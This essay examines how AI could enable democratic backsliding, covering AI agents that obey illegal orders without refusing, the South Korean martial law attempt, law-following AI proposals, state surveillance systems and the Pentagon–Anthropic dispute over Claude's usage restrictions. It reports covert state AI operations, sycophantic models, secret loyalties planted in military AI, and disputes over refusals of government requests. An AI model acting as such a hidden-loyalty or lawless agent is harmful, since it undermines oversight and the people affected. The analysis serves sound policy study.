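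In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, imagines a central model in the Oval Office with separate AI agents for subjects such as defence or the Treasury, each drawing on secret and public data. He expects the president to gain more power from information flowing up to the president than from the president's preferences flowing down. Most current restrictions on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which he says the president need not follow. Privacy rights and record-keeping law would still apply, and it is unclear whether a president may in effect hand a decision to a model. DiNapoli also warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

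This model would make quiet resistance harder, because officials who stall rely on their superiors not noticing. Officials could still refuse orders, since even a better-informed president needs people to carry them out.

### Refusal, leaks, speed and blame

Rozenshtein has since developed the argument with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their paper *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) describes four risks of using AI to do officials' work.

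The most basic effect of replacing officials with AI is that fewer orders would meet resistance. American officials who refuse to break the law have legal protection against dismissal, and those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. They also have their own convictions, which can lead them to refuse. An AI agent has none of these reasons to refuse unless its developers or the law provide one. AI would also leak less. Congress and the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. Developers will build government AI to keep secrets, and officials may then give it their most controversial work.

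A court can halt a human agency partway through an illegal programme, but AI agents could finish one before a court has time to act. Victims would then have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is hard to win from the federal government. They might not even know whom to sue, because an AI agent that hacks a rival politician need not reveal that it works for the state.

These are predictions about what will happen by default, and different designs could change the outcome. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, for example, whether government AI could report abuses to Congress automatically. This might expose more abuses than human whistleblowers do, but a president has little reason to order it, so Congress would probably have to require it.

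An example with invented numbers shows why refusal matters even when it is rare. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each independently refuses with a probability of 5 percent. The probability that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If the officials are replaced with 50 copies of one AI model that also refuses 5 percent of the time, but every copy makes the same decision, the probability that the order goes through rises to 95 percent. The AI is as likely to refuse as any one official, but the leader needs only one favorable decision instead of 50 independent ones.

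The correlation between copies can also hinder the leader. If the model refuses such orders 99 times in 100, all its copies refuse together, and the order succeeds only 1 percent of the time. The leader could not find a more compliant copy, but could try to retrain the model or buy a different one.

Real officials influence one another, and leaders can replace those who refuse. In the example, only two or three of the 50 officials refuse on average. If the leader can replace each of them once, with someone just as likely to refuse, the order's chance of success rises from 8 to 88 percent. Refusal therefore protects much better against a leader who needs an order carried out within hours than against one who has years to replace officials.

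### South Korea and Turkey

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. His decree banned the activities of the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so his plan depended on preventing a vote. The Constitutional Court found that he had sent troops to the Assembly and told a commander to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, according to The Korea Herald's translation of the verdict, *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. At 01:02, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied about six hours after his declaration.

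Several officers had given the lawmakers more time. Won (2025) recounts in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* that Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve helicopter flights through Seoul's airspace, turned the special forces away three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. The special forces arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), the commander of an airborne brigade withheld live ammunition from his soldiers and told them to avoid contact with civilians.

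Troops also went to the National Election Commission to secure its servers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that some of them stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store until the Assembly had voted. But the Constitutional Court found that troops at the commission confiscated the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems.

Ro, Croissant and Kuehn (2025), writing for the German research institute GIGA, give the soldiers less credit. They write that significant parts of the deployed units complied, and that the attempt failed only because opposition parties and citizens mobilised quickly. The opposition leader livestreamed his rush to the Assembly, and civilians kept soldiers out of the main hall. Some lawmakers had to climb a wall to get past the police.

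The vote was decisive because it gave soldiers and officials a clear legal reason to stop. Hesitation alone would probably only have delayed the takeover, since other units were obeying. But lawmakers needed time to get into the building, and the Constitutional Court credited the quick vote both to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Ro and colleagues likewise mention that lawmakers were able to enter because the military was slow to mobilise.

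The resistance came mostly from below the top ranks. Yoon had appointed former pupils of his high school to key positions in the military, police and intelligence service. Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* contrasts the generals, who tried to carry out most of his orders, with the field commanders, who did not. Yoon could fill the senior posts with loyalists, but not every post beneath them. Rozenshtein expects AI to add most to a president's control at these lower levels. If software had cleared the flights without checking their purpose, the helicopters could have landed at around 23:00, two hours before the vote.

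Yoon had more success with an earlier, less visible order. In December 2026 an appeals court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that he also received a life sentence in a separate trial for leading an insurrection. Kim's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he has appealed the life sentence.

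The South Korean government has since moved to protect officials who refuse unlawful orders. In November 2025 it announced plans to abolish rules that oblige civil servants to follow even unlawful commands (Hwang 2025, *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*). By June 2026 the defence ministry was reviewing ways to let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them (Hwang 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*).

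Turkey's government had years to remove thousands of judges and officials, and it had enough loyal people to keep the state running without AI. A leader with that much time and support can overcome officials' resistance by ordinary means. AI would matter most to a leader who cannot find enough loyal staff or cannot wait.

### What friction costs

Officials who can block an illegal order can also block a lawful one. Goldsmith pointed out to Rozenshtein that voters choose the president, not the bureaucracy, and that presidents as different as Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt tried to control it. Staff who follow the president closely may give voters more of what they voted for. Rozenshtein replied that people should imagine AI tools in the hands of a president they oppose. He also described an alternative view that the president, Congress and career officials together represent the public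 better than the president does alone.

Goldsmith's point is strong for ordinary policy, because an official who dislikes the president's approach to wetlands has no better claim than the president to decide it. The point is much weaker for an order that would keep the president in power, because the president's claim to obedience rests on elections. South Koreans had elected Yoon by less than one percentage point, but they had also elected the Assembly he tried to close.

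O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI could improve public administration but disagree among themselves about how large its role should be. They also want research on AI for the other branches. AI might help Congress draft a response to an abuse quickly, give judges expertise to match an agency's, and help citizens bring cases. Government AI could comply with court orders automatically. But the executive branch has more tasks to automate, Congress finds it harder to act as one body, and a president can veto limits on presidential power.

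South Korea's legislature voted against martial law quickly enough without AI, but it also needed soldiers to leave after the vote. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the officer in charge of the Capital Defense Command's troops said he withdrew them after the vote, before Yoon announced the end of martial law. Better AI for legislators and judges will do little if the systems that carry out government orders ignore their decisions.

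### Law-following AI

One remedy is to build the refusal into the software. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law for the people they work for. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Developers would not have to translate statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about laws as written. Lawmakers would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, somewhat as they do on corporations.

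The case for law-following AI is strongest in government, where the threat of later punishment is weak because officials often have immunity and a president can pardon them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that few scholars at a Cambridge workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI even less than it deters human officials. If a model reliably followed the law, the correlation between copies in the toy example would also become a safeguard, because every copy would refuse an illegal order.

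Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that the proposal treats AI like ordinary code, in which designers can make illegal acts nearly impossible. It argues that the behaviour of trained models does not reduce to fixed rules. Many laws also depend on intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers hard to apply to AI. How strictly a model should follow the law is also unresolved. The workshop report suggests that perfect obedience is probably wrong for many laws, for the same reasons that perfect enforcement is.

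Even a well-trained model needs a way to decide what is lawful. It could predict what a court would rule, but a leader who has packed the highest court has changed what that court would rule. It could follow the government's lawyers, but O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter worry about biased opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch. It could form its own view of the constitution, but then the people who train it would gain influence over constitutional disputes without a mandate from voters.

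The law was fairly clear in South Korea. Martial law requires a war or a similar emergency, and there was none. Won describes how the legal director of the Army's 1st Corps called the declaration unconstitutional that night, and that the corps then sent no troops. Yoon later argued that he had meant martial law only as a warning and that courts could not review it. The Constitutional Court unanimously rejected both arguments, but only 111 days after it received the case, as Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. A competent AI model could plausibly have reached the legal director's conclusion that same night. If the drone flights had provoked a North Korean attack, the question would have been much harder for both.

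Colonel Kim asked what the helicopters were for and withheld permission when he got no clear answer, so he did not have to settle the constitutional question. Designers could build a similar delay into government AI, so that it does not carry out any irreversible order against a legislature, court or election authority until someone explains the order's purpose and legal basis. A delay would be harmful in a real emergency, and a president would have a strong incentive to call every case an emergency.

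## What governments' use of AI has shown so far

The AI that governments already use is far simpler than anything in Forethought's scenarios. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six such systems to identify which features help a government act in authoritarian ways. It treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can appear under any kind of government, including one that holds fair elections.

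| System | Where | What it does | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Record licence plates for police, businesses and residents | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for police suspects among passers-by | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Screened welfare applications for fraud | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Identified people as military targets | Reportedly out of use |
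| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Combines surveillance data and flags people to police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments by facial recognition | Expanding |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the event that prompted it, through purchase, design, testing and launch, to its current state. They used public material such as procurement notices, technical audits, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism. At each stage they looked for features that gave the state more power to coerce or watch people, weakened oversight or reduced it to a formality, punished people in advance, or singled out particular groups.

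### A metro payment system and a network of cameras

Moscow's government presented Sfera as a modern way to pay for the metro. By 2022, according to reports cited by Sania and colleagues, the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for protesting. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before large holidays, when no protest had begun. Sfera draws on databases that officials built for other purposes, including passport records and public services. A 2022 Russian law limits how organisations may handle biometric data, but it exempts the police and intelligence services.

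Flock Safety is a private company with cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the data from the cameras they pay for, but they usually have no legal training and face weaker oversight than the police. Federal agencies can get around state laws on licence-plate data because these owners and the police share data informally. Police officers must record a reason for each search, but investigations found many entries too vague to audit. Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. No single authority runs the network, and responsibility is so widely spread that nobody can easily correct or shut down the whole of it.

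Sania and colleagues found merged databases, legal gaps and safeguards that users ignored in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these features to differ sharply between the two. British police have wide discretion over their facial recognition vans because no specific law governs the technology. The Israeli military said that analysts verified Lavender's targets, but investigative reports described analysts spending 20 seconds on each, just to check that the target was male.

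None of this required advanced AI. In Xinjiang, the IJOP takes in data from sophisticated cameras, but simple fixed rules determine whom it flags for detention. Even such simple automated detection already erodes the protection people had when governments lacked enough officials to watch them.

Once a system has a feature that makes abuse possible, what happens next may depend more on the type of government than the paper suggests. SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens and people with non-Western nationalities more often than others. Amsterdam's officials abandoned it after a series of bias audits and after tests showed that it performed worse than the existing method. It is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. Outside evaluators are known to have tested two of the systems with local officials, SlimmeCheck and the British vans, and both were in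 democracies. Sania and colleagues left the features that restrain misuse for later research.

Six cases cannot show how common any of these features are. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation in English, which favours those that journalists or auditors had already found troubling. More importantly, the comparison cannot show that AI caused any loss of democracy, because it does not measure a country's institutions before and after it adopted a system, or compare the country with a similar one that did not adopt one. The paper lists the United States as a liberal democracy. V-Dem has since stopped classifying it as one, but the comparison offers no evidence that licence-plate cameras contributed to that change.

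### Ranking countries by exposure

Four researchers have built a pilot index to measure how exposed 27 countries are to democratic backsliding made worse by AI. Higher scores mean less exposure. The index averages five drivers: economic inequality, the quality of public information, splits within the elite, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarization. Denmark scores highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The top ten are all liberal democracies.

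That result is partly built into the index. Only 29 of its 117 indicators concern AI, and the other 88 measure the general health of a democracy. The researchers included those 88 so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same AI capabilities. This is a reasonable assumption, but it means the ranking cannot also be used as evidence that democracies are better protected. A ranking based on the 29 AI indicators alone would show how much the index adds to existing democracy scores.

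The choice of average also affects the ranking. New Zealand is 10th when the index uses the ordinary arithmetic mean and 19th when it uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores. A country that scores 80 on four drivers and 30 on the fifth has an arithmetic mean of 70 but a geometric mean of about 66. New Zealand falls because its polarization score is relatively weak. The arithmetic mean assumes that strong institutions can make up for a divided public, but whether they can is one of the main open questions in research on backsliding. Polarization is also the driver whose indicators agree least with one another, so New Zealand's fall depends on the least reliable part of the index. The ranking changed little when the researchers varied their other choices, such as how they filled in missing data.

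The index also leaves out AI inside the executive branch, as its creators acknowledge, so a country could rank near the top and still face the danger that Rozenshtein and O'Keefe describe.

### Protest and facial recognition in China

The strongest statistical evidence that AI helps a government keep power comes from China, an autocracy. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched more than 9,000 episodes of unrest there with records of almost three million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

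To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is unrelated to police budgets. Weather that encourages protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of places with and without the technology, although places that bought a lot of it may also have policed protest more heavily in other ways. The companies that won the contracts went on to produce more software for both the state and commercial customers, so repression also helped the industry grow.

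China already lacked competitive national elections, so the study shows how AI can help an autocracy survive, but not whether it can turn a democracy into one. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, addresses that question more directly. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, and that the imports coincided with a decline in their institutions. But a leader who is already dismantling democracy has good reason to buy surveillance technology, so the decline may have led to the purchases.

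### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented US case concerns what the executive branch may do with AI it has bought. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background, most of it undisputed. Intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic announced a deal to supply all three branches of government.

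Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could select a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

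On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, which he accused of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

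Within about a week of the order, agencies including the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Securities and Exchange Commission had begun to block or cancel Claude. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using it. A president who dislikes the limits on an AI model needs only an afternoon to order the whole government to stop using it, which is much faster than replacing officials who object.

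### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration then removed the labels at issue in that case and allowed officials and contractors to keep using Claude. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

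Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but held that the sweeping ban went much further. She gave several reasons to doubt that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. The day after he formally designated the company a risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, the government was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

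The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September, the court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

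The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the government did not have to present an American company as an adversary. The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that the First Amendment does not protect such a refusal. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

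Whether the dispute belongs in the study of backsliding depends on the government's motive. If Lin is right, the government used its buying power to punish a critic, much as the Turkish government could withhold contracts from media owners whose outlets criticised Erdoğan. If the D.C. Circuit is right, a customer and a supplier failed to agree on terms. Neither account involves AI doing work that an official would have refused to do.

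### Whether a supplier's terms are a check

Forethought argued that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. This proved true in a narrow sense, since Anthropic kept both restrictions even though the Pentagon pressed for months and threatened severe penalties. But the Pentagon could look for another supplier. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth said at the February meeting that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

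One company's terms therefore restrain a government only if rival companies insist on similar terms, or if the company's models are too good to give up. The quality of Anthropic's models gave it some leverage. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA started using its Mythos model in April, weeks after the president had told every agency to stop using the company's products.

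The restrictions were also weak because they were only written terms. The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If the Pentagon had agreed to the terms and then ignored them, Anthropic might never have found out. A refusal trained into the model is harder to ignore because it stays in the model wherever it runs.

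### The supplier as a security risk

The government argues that such refusals are the problem. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission, in real time, whenever it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Hegseth also objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the future of the armed forces, which applies Goldsmith's point about the bureaucracy to a supplier.

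The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the Pentagon's doubts that Claude would work when needed. The appeals court noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The doubts also stemmed from a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

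Lin's ruling casts doubt on many of the details. Lin described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and wrote that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began with a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is installed. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

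Even after these corrections, the general worry remains. Forethought warns that a company could plant a secret loyalty in military AI, and tests before deployment might miss it. But that danger exists with every supplier, so excluding one company does little to reduce it. Anthropic differed from its rivals mainly in openly refusing a contract term, which a company with a secret loyalty would have had strong reason to accept. Forethought recommends outside audits and several independent suppliers, which address the danger more directly.

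The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is also a problem for law-following AI, which depends on refusals trained into the model. In principle, an AI that refuses only illegal orders is compatible with a contract for "all lawful uses", but the model may refuse an order that the department considers lawful, and the department could then describe the refusal as a security risk. A supplier would be better protected if Congress had required the refusals.

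Government lawyers have described the ban more narrowly than Hegseth did. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the appeals ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

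On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the September ruling, an AI company that refuses some military uses risks losing the rest of its defence business as well as the contract in dispute.
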